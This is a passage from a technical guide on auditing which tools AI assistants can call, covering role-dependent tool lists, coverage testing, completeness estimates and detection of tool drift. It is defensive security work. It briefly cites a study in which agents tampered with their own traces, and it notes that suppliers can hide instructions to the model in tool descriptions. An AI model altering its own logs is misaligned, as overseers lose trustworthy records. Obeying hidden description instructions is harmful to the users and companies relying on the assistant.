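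| Using an administrator's token | An ordinary account gets a different list |
| Trusting a cached list | The server's log has no `tools/list` request from the time of the query |
| Testing only one client | Another client, or a plain HTTP request, gets a different number of tools |

Querying a server with an administrator's token helps find as many tools as possible, but it doesn't show which tools other users have. A server may offer an administrator 20 tools and an ordinary employee 5. If the inventory lists all 20 as available to everyone, reviewers will waste time on problems that don't exist. The administrator's list may also lack tools that the server offers only to other roles. The team should therefore repeat the query for each role and screen, and save every list.

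Cached lists are easy to mistake for live ones. For example, LangChain's *List MCP tools* describes a request that returns a registered server's tools but contacts the server only if the saved copy is no longer fresh. MCP replies include a suggested lifetime for such copies. If a tool added this morning is missing from the list, the team should query the server directly before concluding that the release failed.

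Two clients that both follow the protocol can also list different tools from the same reply. Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a parameter so that HTTP clients copy its value into a header, but it forbids this for parameters of the type "number". Suppose a server marks the numeric `amount` parameter of a refund tool. A client that connects over HTTP must drop the whole tool from its list and should log a warning. A client that runs the same server locally may ignore the mark and keep the tool. A team that tested only over HTTP would miss a refund tool that employees with the local version can use.

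## Finding tools that appear only on some screens, for some roles or at some stages

A recorded request shows the tools that one user had on one screen at one moment. In the invented customer-support product, 10 of the 22 tools the code search found by name were missing from the supervisor's request. To find out whether those 10 are dead code or appear elsewhere, the team has to learn what makes the list change, then capture the list in enough contexts. A context is one combination of role, screen, workflow stage and settings.

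### Tools that a page adds and removes

With WebMCP, a web page offers a tool to an agent by calling `document.modelContext.registerTool`, and it can withdraw the tool at any time. In this invented example, a panel offers a tool only while it is open:

```js
const panel = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "waive_fee",
  description: "Waives the late fee on the open case.",
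  inputSchema: { type: "object", properties: {} },
  execute: async () => waiveFee(currentCase)
}, { signal: panel.signal });

// When the panel closes:
panel.abort();
```

The last line removes the tool, as *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains. A tester who never opens the panel won't see `waive_fee`, even on the right screen.

Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that each new page must register its own tools. Many products are single-page applications, which redraw one page instead of loading new ones and can add or remove tools whenever the displayed content changes. Reviewers therefore can't rely on the web address to tell which tools are available.

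Front-end libraries can tie tools to parts of the screen. In TanStack's *WebMCP Tools*, a component that calls `useWebMCPTools` makes its tools available while it is on the screen, and the library removes them when the component closes. If a designer moves that component to another screen, its tools move too, without any change to the code that defines them.

A page can also turn an HTML form into a tool by adding the attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription`. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests adding or removing these attributes to control when the tool is available. A code search for `registerTool` won't find these forms, so the team should also search for `toolname`. It should search for `navigator.modelContext` too, which is the older location of the interface. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Chrome deprecated this location in version 150 but still supported it in August.

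MCPcat, a vendor of MCP software, warns that in a single-page application, a tool registered on the homepage stays available after the user moves to a different view unless the application unregisters it. A billing screen could therefore have more tools when the user clicks through from the homepage than when they open it from a bookmark. The team should test both routes.

The order in which panels open can also affect which tools are available. According to TanStack, the browser rejects a tool if another part of the page has already registered its name, and the library then removes every tool the failed call had added. Suppose two panels each have a tool named `search`, and the second also has one named `merge_cases`. If both panels are open, `merge_cases` may be missing, but a user who opens only the second panel will have it.

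### Capturing the list from a page

A short script can save the list each time it changes:

```js
const captures = [];

async function capture() {
  const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
  captures.push({ page: location.href, time: Date.now(), tools });
}

document.modelContext.addEventListener("toolchange", capture);
await capture();
```

Listening for changes to the tool list is more reliable than checking once after the page loads. McManus (2026), in *Feedback from a complex SaaS*, describes a large web application made of several smaller ones, each of which registers its own tools when the user navigates to it. The agent kept looking for the new tools before the page had registered them, and McManus had to add a one-second wait for it to work reliably. A test script that checks too early will record an incomplete list without raising an error.

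McManus also found that one browser extension, connected to Google's Gemini, didn't detect new tools until the user sent another prompt. Another extension, connected to Claude Code, detected them while it was still working on the first prompt. The script above shows what the page offered, so it may list tools that a particular agent had not received.

The script can also miss tools from other sites, because `getTools()` returns only tools from the page's own site by default. If the page embeds a chat widget or payment form from another company, the script can get that company's tools only if it names the company's site in the request and the company has chosen to share them. Otherwise, the team has to run the script inside the embedded frame. The script also misses tools that need the user's approval if the site uses TanStack, which doesn't register them because WebMCP can't enforce that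 approval. The site's own assistant could still have these tools, and they are likely to be the riskier ones.

Few companies will have many page tools yet. Microsoft still calls WebMCP experimental and offers it for testing in Edge version 159 or later. Tiwari wrote in August 2026 that no mainstream agent was using WebMCP tools. If the search of the page code finds no registrations, the team can skip this part and repeat the search later.

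### Filters in the host

For tools in the host's own code, the list usually depends on ordinary conditions. The invented product's filter might look like this:

```python
def tools_for(user, screen):
    tools = [look_up_order, add_note]
    if user.role == "supervisor" and screen == "close_case":
        tools.append(issue_refund)
    if user.plan == "enterprise":
        tools.append(search_audit_log)
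    if flags.is_on("bulk_export", user):
        tools.append(export_customers)
    return tools
```

The last condition uses a feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn a feature on for some users without releasing new code. Developers often use flags to try a feature on a small share of users first. If `bulk_export` is on for 5% of accounts, the tester's account probably isn't one of them. The flag appears in the code, but its current setting is usually in a database or a separate flag service. The team should read the setting there and force the flag on for a test account.

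Pricing plans cause a similar problem. Companies often give their employees' accounts a special internal plan, which may not have the same tools as any plan a customer can buy.

### Tools for each stage of a task

A host can also give the model different tools as a task progresses, for example by keeping a list for each stage:

```python
TOOLS_BY_STAGE = {
    "new":      [look_up_order, assign_case],
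    "dispute":  [look_up_order, request_evidence],
    "resolved": [look_up_order, send_survey],
}
```

Offering only the tools for a case's current stage keeps the list short and stops the model from, say, sending a satisfaction survey in the middle of a dispute. But a tester who only opens new cases will never see `request_evidence`, which is offered only during a dispute. The stage is normally stored with the case, so the tester has to work through the earlier stages or create a test case that is already in dispute.

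A forum post, *Question about WebMCP logic*, describes a small blackjack game that changes its tools at each phase of play. An AI player and an AI dealer share the page, and both use a tool named `get_my_hand`. It returns the player's cards during the player's turn and the dealer's full hand, including any card the player shouldn't see, during the dealer's turn. The game uses a method since removed from the WebMCP draft, but developers can build the same thing with the current draft.

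In a business product, a tool named `get_case` could return a summary at one stage and the customer's bank details at another, under the same definition. Comparing tool names between the two turns would not reveal this difference. The team should therefore read the function behind each tool for conditions that depend on role or stage, and record any differences in the inventory's "Data read" field.

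### Lists that depend on credentials

A tool server that varies its list by credentials might work like this invented one, which offers a tool that changes cases only if the token has permission to write:

```python
def list_tools(token):
    tools = [search_cases]
    if "cases:write" in token.scopes:
        tools.append(update_case)
    return tools
```

The team should query such a server once for each set of permissions its users have, which may not match their job roles. Two supervisors can get different tool lists if one of them declined a permission when connecting the server.

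Before running all these queries, the team should check which credentials the host sends. If the host uses one service account for everyone, one query with that account's credentials is usually enough.

### The MCP rule against lists that change after a call

Until July 2026, an MCP server could also change its list of tools partway through a session, a series of requests that the server treated as belonging together. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that lists the tools `query` and `list_tables` only after the model has called another tool, `connect_database`. An auditor who only requested the list would not have seen those two tools.

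Session length was unpredictable because it depended on the client. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call. Most desktop programs started one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically started one per page load. So two auditors using different clients could have seen different lists from the same server.

Alexander's proposal, SEP-2567, became part of MCP on 28 July 2026. It removed sessions from the protocol and restricted how lists can vary. The reply to `tools/list` may still depend on the credentials sent with the request, and it may change over time, for instance when the operator releases a new version or when a user's plan or permissions change. But it must not vary from one connection to another or change as a side effect of another request. The same rules apply to lists of resources and prompts.

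The database server now has to list all three tools from the start. When the model calls `connect_database`, it gets back an identifier, which it passes to `query` as the `connection_id` argument. If the model calls `query` without a valid identifier, the server returns an error with an instruction to connect first.

Alexander made this change mainly so that clients could store and reuse tool lists. Under the old rules, an agent that started many helper agents had to fetch every server's list again for each helper, because any server might have changed its list. The change also helps auditors, because tools that used to appear only after a certain call now have to be in the list from the beginning.

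The rule also gives auditors a conformance test, a way to check whether a server follows the specification:

1. Request the full list with a test account's credentials.
2. Open another connection with the same credentials and request the list again.
3. On a test copy of the server, call tools that seem to set something up, such as those with "connect", "open" or "select" in their names.
4. Request the list once more and compare all three.

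Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, but doesn't require it, so the script should sort the lists before comparing them. If the sorted lists differ, the team should check whether the operator released an update or changed the account's permissions during the test. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the team can try only some of the possible calls.

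Some cases are hard to judge. If a tool named `upgrade_plan` moves the user to a more expensive plan, new tools may appear afterward. The rule allows a list to change with the user's plan, but not as a side effect of a request. The team doesn't need to settle whether this change is allowed, only to add "plan" to the factors it tests.

Caching is also worth checking. Replies to `tools/list` now include a field, `cacheScope`, that controls whether a shared intermediary such as a gateway may store the list. If a server varies its list by credentials but marks it "public", a gateway could store a supervisor's list and send it to an ordinary employee, or the other way around. An auditor who queries through that gateway might get the wrong list for the role being tested.

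### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't apply to servers on older versions of MCP. Alexander planned no transition period in which one version would support both systems. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old version until their developers change them, and clients that support both versions will keep using the old one with them. Local servers that keep information in memory will also continue to work, although under the proposal their developers should stop relying on this. For any server that doesn't support the new version, the team should assume the list can still change after a call.

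Alexander also reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen repositories of open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified each one. In 90.0% of them, the server's own code did not refer to session IDs. Another 6.3% contained only routing or setup code for them, and 2.5% used them to track application data, such as a shopping cart. The rest were gateways that used the IDs to route requests (0.7%) and servers that tied login data to them (0.5%).

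The survey found that 90% of servers didn't use session IDs, which doesn't mean that 90% had fixed tool lists. Local servers never had session IDs, so one of them could have added tools after a call and still been counted in the 90%. A server that kept a shopping cart for each session may have offered everyone the same three tools, even though it used session IDs. Alexander is probably right that a fixed set of tools is the common case, but the survey didn't measure how common it is.

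The rule also does not apply to hosts or pages. A host can receive the same complete list from a server every time and still show the model different parts of it on different screens. In the invented product, the rule covers the shipping-rates server but not the filter that controls when `issue_refund` appears.

### A procedure for covering the contexts

Since no protocol rule will make the host's list stay the same, the team has to go through the contexts systematically:

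1. Name the factors that can change the list.
2. Read each factor's possible values from the code or the system that stores them.
3. Put the product into each context, using test accounts and test data.
4. Capture the list, along with a label for the context.
5. Combine the lists into one, keeping a record of where each tool appeared.

For the invented product, the first two steps might produce this table:

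| Factor | Where to find its values | How to set it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The list of roles in the permissions code | One test account for each role |
| Screen | The front end's route table | Open the screen, then wait for the list to settle |
| Workflow stage | The code that moves a case from one stage to the next | Create a test case at that stage |
| Sales plan | The billing system | Change the test company's plan |
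| Feature flags | The flag service | Force each flag on for the test account |

The team should take the list of screens, roles and stages from the code rather than from documentation or memory. A product's help pages may describe four roles, while the code has a fifth that only the company's technicians use. That role may have the most powerful tools.

Some combinations will be impossible, such as a customer on a screen that only staff can open. Reviewers should record these as "could not be reached", so that nobody later mistakes an untested context for one without tools.

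The combined list will contain every tool that appeared in at least one tested context. It can still omit tools that the host never lists but would run if called, and finding those requires a separate test. If the host uses deferred loading, the team should capture both the request and the host's full tool registry in each context.

### From 360 contexts to 72

The invented product has 5 roles, 12 screens and 6 workflow stages, which makes 5 × 12 × 6 = 360 contexts. If a script can set up each context and capture its tool list in 30 seconds, all 360 will take three hours, so the team should run them all.

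Four on/off feature flags multiply the number of contexts by 16, to 5,760. Three sales plans raise it to 17,280, which would take the same script six days. If a person has to click through the product to reach each context, even 360 may be too many.

Pairwise testing reduces the work by choosing contexts so that every two values from different factors appear together at least once. For the product's three main factors, 72 contexts are enough. There are 12 × 6 = 72 pairs of a screen and a stage, and each context contains only one of them, so no smaller set could cover them all. To cover the roles as well, the team tests every screen at every stage once and changes the role each time:

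| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 1 | Customer | Trainee | Support agent | Supervisor | Administrator | Customer |
| Screen 2 | Trainee | Support agent | Supervisor | Administrator | Customer | Trainee |
| Screen 3 | Support agent | Supervisor | Administrator | Customer | Trainee | Support agent |

The pattern continues down to screen 12. Each row has six cells and goes through the five roles in order, so every role appears on every screen. Each column has twelve cells and also contains all five roles, so every role appears at every stage.

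These 72 tests will find any tool whose appearance depends on just one or two of the three factors. For example, `issue_refund` appears for supervisors on the case-closing screen at any stage. That is 6 of the 360 contexts, and the plan includes at least one of them. If the team picked 72 contexts at random, it would miss the tool about 26% of the time.

The plan can miss a tool that depends on screen, role and stage together. Suppose `waive_fee` appears only for a supervisor, on the case-closing screen, while the case is in dispute. It then appears in one of the 360 contexts. The plan includes 72 of them, so if that context is equally likely to be any of the 360, the team has a 20% chance of finding the tool.

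This is a serious weakness for a security review. Pairwise testing works well when most problems depend on only one or two factors, but developers tend to put the most conditions on the tools they worry about most. The tools that the 72 tests miss may therefore be more dangerous than the ones they find.

### Using the code to choose the remaining tests

The team can find out which of the other 288 contexts matter by reading the code. For each tool, it lists the conditions that must be true for the tool to appear. If the conditions involve only one or two of the factors in the plan, the 72 tests already cover them. If they involve three, the team adds a context that meets all the conditions. `waive_fee` requires one more test, bringing the total to 73.

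The full condition may be spread over several files. In this invented React code, no line mentions a tool:

```jsx
function CaseClosingScreen({ user, currentCase }) {
  return (
    <>
      <CaseSummary />
      {user.role === "supervisor" && currentCase.stage === "dispute" &&
        <FeeWaiverPanel />}
    </>
  );
}
```

A search for `waive_fee` leads to `FeeWaiverPanel`, which registers the tool without any condition, so a reviewer who stopped there would think it was always available. The conditions on role and stage are in the component that displays the panel, and the condition on the screen is in the route table. The reviewer has to trace what displays each component, up to the top level of the application.

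Reading the conditions in the code can also reveal factors nobody had thought of. A line such as `if order.total > 500` means the order total affects which tools are listed, so the team needs one test order below that amount and another above it. A tool's availability might also depend on the customer's country, the time of day or whether the user is on a phone.

The host can help check this work by logging each condition and whether it was true. A condition that was never true during the tests points to either a context the tests missed or code that no longer does anything.

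Suppose that, in the invented product, the 72 tests find 8 of the 10 named tools missing from the supervisor's request. `waive_fee` turns up in the 73rd test. The log shows that the last condition, for `export_customers`, was never true because the `bulk_export` flag was off. The team turns the flag on, runs one more test and finds the tool. Without the code, the team would have had to turn on flags that it didn't know existed.

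A team reviewing a product it bought may not have the code. It can ask the supplier when each tool appears, or test as many combinations of screen, role and stage as it can, starting with the most powerful roles.

### Getting the product into each state

Reaching a context can be harder than choosing it, and researchers who build web security scanners have worked on this problem for years. A scanner visits the pages of a web application and tests them for flaws, so it misses any flaw on a page it never reaches.

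*Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) showed that a scanner misses a lot if it treats an application as a fixed set of pages. In one example, an application has a home page, a login page and a page for viewing data. The home page links to the viewing page only after the user has logged in. A scanner that visits the home page once, before logging in, will never find that link.

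The scanner works out the application's state from the outside. If it sends the same request twice and gets a page with different links, it infers that a request it sent in between changed the state. It then estimates which one, favoring recent requests, those that submit data and those that have changed the state before. It uses many such observations to map the application's states and the requests that lead from one to another.

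The researchers compared their scanner with two others and a simple download program on eight web applications, and it ran the most code in every one. It used the same testing component as w3af, one of the other scanners, so the difference between their results came from how they explored the application. The reported gain over w3af ranged from about half a percent to 140.71%. In one application, w3af missed a flaw in a comment form because it had logged itself out before testing the page.

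The same idea works for tools, because a tool list shows what the model can do, just as the links on a page show what a user can do there. If the team captures the list twice for the same role, screen and stage and gets different results, some other factor must have changed. For example, a supervisor's list might grow after the supervisor opens an attachment. By capturing some contexts more than once, the team can find factors it missed in the code.

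The scanner's way of exploring also saves time. It explores as much as possible of one state before doing anything that might change it, because some changes are permanent. In the invented product, a closed case can't be reopened. The team could take one test case, capture all 12 screens for all 5 roles while the case is new, and only then move it to the next stage. Repeating this at each stage would cover all 360 contexts with five stage changes. Finishing all the stages for one role before starting the next would require a new case for each role and 25 stage changes in total.

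Doupé and colleagues ran each application in a virtual machine so that they could reset it after testing made permanent changes. A team can do the same by restoring a copy of the test database. Before each capture, the team should also check that the test account is still logged in. Otherwise, it may repeat w3af's mistake and record a guest's tools as a supervisor's.

Their method assumes that only the user's requests change the state, and the researchers had to modify three of the eight applications to reduce the influence of factors such as time. A company can't do that with a live product, where a colleague may release an update or change a flag during the tests. The team should note the product's version at the start and repeat the first few captures at the end. If the repeated captures differ from the originals, some results in between may be out of date.

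*SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) says that automated scanners discover only a fraction of what modern web applications can do. A scanner may miss buttons that are coded as ordinary text labels. It may also click outside a pop-up form and close it before filling it in, or enter text that the server rejects.

The researchers' own scanner looks for what a person could see and click, and uses a language model to fill in forms. On nine applications, it ran at least 46% more code on average than any of six other scanners. It also ran 16% more than all six combined, which suggests that running several older scanners together wouldn't make up for their weaknesses. The researchers measured how much code the scanners ran and how many flaws they found, so their results don't show how many tools a scanner would reveal.

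The team will often get a better inventory by reusing tests that the product's developers have already written. Many companies have scripts that log in, open a case and take it through to the end, using valid form entries. Recording the available tools after each step would give the team lists from deep inside the product without crawling. A scanner can then look for screens that the scripts never open.

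### Comparing the lists by role

The team can then compare the lists to see which tools the product reserves for certain roles. Sun, Xu and Su (2011), in *Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, did this with web pages. Their program reads an application's source code and builds a site map for each role, showing the pages that role can reach by following links. Any page on the administrator's map but not on the ordinary user's is presumably meant for administrators only, so the program checks whether an ordinary user could open it directly.

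One of their examples is an application with a page for adding users and another for deleting them. The application shows the links to these pages only to administrators, but only the page for deleting users checks whether the user is an administrator. An ordinary user could therefore add an account by typing in the address of the page for adding users.

The researchers tested seven real applications, two of them in both an old and a patched version. The program found eight flaws, four of them previously unknown, and raised two false alarms. It correctly identified 119 protected pages. For each application, a person had to write at most ten lines describing the roles and starting pages.

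A team can compare tools in the same way. Any tool on the supervisor's combined list but not on the support agent's is a candidate for a later test, in which the team tries to call it from the support agent's session. The comparison takes almost no work once the captures exist.

But it needs more captures than the 72-context plan provides. That plan tests each pair of a screen and a stage with only one role. Suppose `request_evidence` appears for everyone on the messages screen during a dispute, and the plan happens to test that combination with a trainee. The tool will then appear only on the trainee's list and look reserved for trainees. Before concluding that a tool is limited to some roles, the team should try the other roles on the same screen and at the same stage where it appeared. This adds at most four captures per tool, and usually fewer, because several tools will share a context.

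Sun and colleagues also had to assume that developers intended each role to see the links the application shows it. If a developer had mistakenly shown ordinary users a link to an administrators' page, the program would have treated the page as open to everyone and reported nothing. They therefore let developers name sensitive pages by hand. Tools can be exposed by the same mistake. If the invented product accidentally listed `export_customers` for every role, the tool would be on all five lists, and comparing them would show no difference. The team can catch this only by checking each role's list against the tools the company meant that role to have.

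## Checking that the list is complete and keeping it current

The finished list doesn't show how many tools the team missed, even if the team tested every context it could reach. The team can get some idea by comparing the list with logs of real calls, by planting test tools and counting how many the process finds, and by estimating the number of unseen tools from the overlap between two search methods. The list will also start to go out of date with the next release, so the team needs controls that detect changes.

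### Comparing the list with real calls

If a tool has run and isn't in the inventory, the team missed it. The best place to log tool calls is the host code that carries out the model's requests, because it handles both the host's own functions and tools on servers. Calls to tools that the provider runs, such as web search, don't pass through that code, so the team has to get them from the provider's responses.

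Suppose the log of the invented customer-support product contains 33 tool names for the past 90 days, and 30 of them are in the inventory. The other three need different treatment:

| Name in the log | What the team finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `shipping__get_rates` | The host puts the server's name in front of each tool's name | Already in the inventory as `get_rates` |
| `delete_customer` | Every call failed because no such tool exists | Not a miss, but the model may have invented the name or a user may have been guessing |
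| `resend_invoice` | The tool ran successfully on the first day of each month | A miss |

The last tool belongs to a scheduled job in a separate repository, which runs the assistant at night without a user or a screen. The team had tested only combinations of role, screen and workflow stage, so it never captured the job's tools. The team should add `resend_invoice` to the inventory and also capture the whole list of tools that the job sends to the model, since it may contain others that haven't run yet.

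Checking the list against a log can reveal missing tools, but it can't prove that the list is complete, because some of the most dangerous tools run very rarely. The team should also store the log where none of the assistant's tools can write, because *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a study in which agents tampered with their own traces.

### Planting test tools

A team can test how well its search process works by having someone outside the search team add 20 harmless tools to a test copy of the product. The searchers then follow their usual procedure without knowing where the added tools are. If they find 17 of the 20, the process has a detection rate of 85%.

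With only 20 tools, that figure is quite uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on a small sample, runs from about 64% to 95%. Even finding all 20 would leave the lower end at 84%. Planting more tools narrows the interval. Finding 51 out of 60 is also 85%, but the interval is about 74% to 92%.

The result is useful only if the planted tools are about as hard to find as real ones. A tool named `test_tool_07` that appears on every screen would be too easy to find. A better one has an ordinary name, returns a fixed message and appears only under realistic conditions, such as for one role during a dispute, behind a feature flag or on the second page of a server's tool list.

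Researchers who study software inspections can make planted errors realistic by reusing real ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. The researchers had put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document, including ones made while writing it and ones found later in development. A tool team can likewise recreate the conditions that hid tools from earlier searches, such as the scheduled job.

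The team should also look at which tools the searchers missed. Suppose they found all 12 of the planted tools that depended on a single condition, but only 5 of the 8 that depended on three. The detection rate for the second group is 63%, with an interval of about 31% to 86%. This rate matters more than the overall 85%, because developers often put the most conditions on their riskiest tools.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of the total. If the same process found 90 real tools at a rate of 85%, the company has about 106. The interval for 17 out of 20 gives a range of 95 to 141 for that total.

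### Estimating the unseen tools from two methods

A team can estimate how many tools there are with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. To apply this to tools, the team treats two search methods as the two catches.

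Suppose the company behind the invented product searches all its assistants for tools. It finds 80 by code search and 60 by live capture, and 50 are in both lists, so it has found 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 different tools. Code search found 50 of the 60 tools in the live capture, or about 83%. If code search also found 83% of all the company's tools, the total is 80 ÷ 0.83, or about 96, so about 6 tools are in neither list.

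That simple calculation tends to be too high when the counts are small, and it fails completely if the lists have no tools in common. Chapman's formula corrects for this:

```text
estimate = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1
         = (80 + 1)(60 + 1) / (50 + 1) − 1
         ≈ 96
```

n1 and n2 are the numbers of tools that each method found, and m is the number that both found. The estimate's standard error is about 3.3 by the usual formula, so a 95% range goes up to about 102. The lower end can't be below 90, because the team has already found 90 tools.

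The team has to match the two lists carefully. If it failed to recognize 5 of the 50 shared tools because the host had renamed them, m would be 45 and the estimate would rise from 96 to 106.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the methods are independent, meaning that a tool's chance of appearing in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. If both methods miss the same tools, the estimate is too low. Suppose the company has 120 tools, and 24 of them come from a supplier's catalogue that neither method can read. The other 96 produce the same counts of 80, 60 and 50. The formula still gives 96, and a reviewer can't tell from the counts that the other 24 exist.

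Medical researchers have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital staff who code a diagnosis in the national hospital database are often the same people who report it to the other registers. A case they overlook may be missing from every register. With tools, the common cause may be a feature flag that a developer forgot to document, which the people searching the code don't recognize and the testers don't turn on.

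A team can also create this dependence itself by using the code to choose which contexts to test. This is a good way to find more tools, but it makes the live capture miss what the code search missed. For the estimate, the team should use only captures from contexts it chose without looking at the code search results.

The estimate will instead be too high if code search finds mainly the host's own tools and live capture finds mainly tools on servers, because the lists will have little in common. It's better to estimate the two groups separately.

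*Performance of French medico-administrative databases* recommends using at least three sources, because two alone can't show whether they depend on each other. A tool team's call log already provides a third source. But a third list doesn't reveal tools missing from all three, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that the method's assumptions can't be directly tested. More lists also may not help much in practice. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* mentions a study that used capture-recapture to count labeling errors found by several language models. The study's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

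The Chapman estimate is therefore probably a minimum when both methods tend to miss the same tools. If the team has found 90 tools, an estimate of 140 is a good reason to keep searching, but an estimate of 91 is only weak evidence that the search is finished. Planted tools usefully complement the estimate because the team can put them where it suspects both methods miss tools.

### How a tool changes behind an unchanged name

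A complete list can still be wrong about what a tool does if the tool or its definition has changed since it was reviewed. This change is called drift, and it often leaves the tool's name the same.

A tool's definition may change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets a model run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` parameter that accepts any text. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible. But a company might have written its rules about allowed commands for one shell, and the model could now choose another.

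A tool's code may also change while its definition stays the same. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email through Postmark. Its author had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public package registry. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the author. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads, which doesn't show how many people used the malicious version.

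Changes like this can also make a tool safer. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two releases of the MCP project's reference server for Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The relevant definition was the same in both, but a certain argument made the older release create a file it shouldn't have, while the newer one rejected the argument. One release of DBHub, a database server, let a call change data even in read-only mode, and a later release refused the same call.

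A version change can alter the effect of a call that somebody has already approved. If a call to GitHub's `create_repository` tool omits the `private` setting, version 1.4 makes the new repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. Kim and Kang ran both versions behind one address, as a company might during an upgrade. When a call written for version 1.4 reached version 1.3, the resulting request was for a public repository. Including `private: true` in the call prevented this, so hosts shouldn't rely on default values for settings that affect security.

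A registry entry can also keep its name but point to a new server address. Customers who follow it may then send their data to a different machine, possibly under a different owner.

### The September 2026 census

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often entries in MCP's official public registry change. Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, with 72,606 version records. Only the 8,900 servers with more than one version could show a change. For each of these, Kraishan compared every version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons in total.

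The comparisons covered each server's description, software packages and remote endpoint addresses. They didn't cover tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. A server could therefore replace every tool without appearing in the census results.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or endpoints | 4,547 | 51.1% |
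| At least one "silent" change, with the same identifiers but a different meaning or destination | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.16% |

The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds. Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, so even a corrected spelling mistake would count, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. Moved endpoints are a better warning sign, although Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations. Servers with moved endpoints make up 1.7% of the whole registry, which includes servers with only one version.

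Kraishan also ran a scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers. Among those with several versions, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This doesn't show that silent changes cause security flaws, and Kraishan suggests that careless development may lead to both. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, which the census separately links to more findings. When Kraishan checked a sample of the findings by hand, only 56% were real.

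Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. Only 11.9% of entries changed in any way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. About three-quarters of the servers never changed. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions and covered up to 11 months.

Bharti also tested whether an auditor could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and it couldn't catch new servers. New servers deserve extra attention, because entries changed several times as often in their first week as in their tenth. Bharti recommends reviewing an entry whenever its text changes and checking the whole catalogue at regular intervals. Bharti studied registry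 text, but the same policy makes sense for an inventory of tools.

### What each control catches

Companies have several ways to catch drift, and each works on only some kinds of change:

| Change | Stored hash of the definition | Exact version pin | Build check | Gateway that checks names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own developers add a tool | Yes | No | Yes | Only if calls go through it |
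| A remote server adds a tool | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A remote server adds a parameter to an approved tool | Yes | No | No | No |
| A new package release changes only the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| A remote server changes only its code | No | No | No | No |

### Storing and comparing hashes

The team computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each definition it approves, stores it in the inventory and regularly compares it with the hash of the current definition:

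```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the keys prevents a false alarm when a server sends the same fields in a different order. Every program that computes the hash has to prepare the text the same way. When Bharti compared a scanner's stored hashes with the registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false, because one program had removed extra spaces and the other hadn't.

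The hash should cover the whole definition. Ameur and colleagues found that older versions of the scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so they gave no warning when a tool gained a parameter. The team should also compare each new definition with the last one it reviewed, even if it has seen other versions in between. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that a series of small changes that each look harmless can turn a safe tool into a malicious one.

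Companies can't count on AI applications to ask for approval again when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including VS Code, Claude Code and Cursor, and found none that did so when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, though they couldn't determine how two of the eight behaved. Some products store approvals under the tool's name, so an approval still applies after the tool changes.

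One reason may be the number of approval requests. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public servers, published over 21 months. Requiring approval after every change to a definition would have produced 2,004 requests for existing tools. Ignoring changes to descriptions and titles would have reduced this to 1,197. Their own rule requires approval only when the new schema might allow something the old one didn't, which produced 645 requests. For example, it doesn't require approval when an optional parameter becomes required.

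That rule does not cover descriptions, where a supplier can hide instructions to the model. A security team could use the full hash to detect every change and a rule like this to decide which changes to review first.

### Pinning versions

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package instead of the latest one, so the team can review each new version before allowing it. Someone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would not have received the line of code that copied emails.

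A pin also keeps out security fixes. A company that stayed on the older Git server would have kept its flaw, so someone has to be responsible for reviewing updates promptly. Pinning a package doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on, so the team should use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each one.

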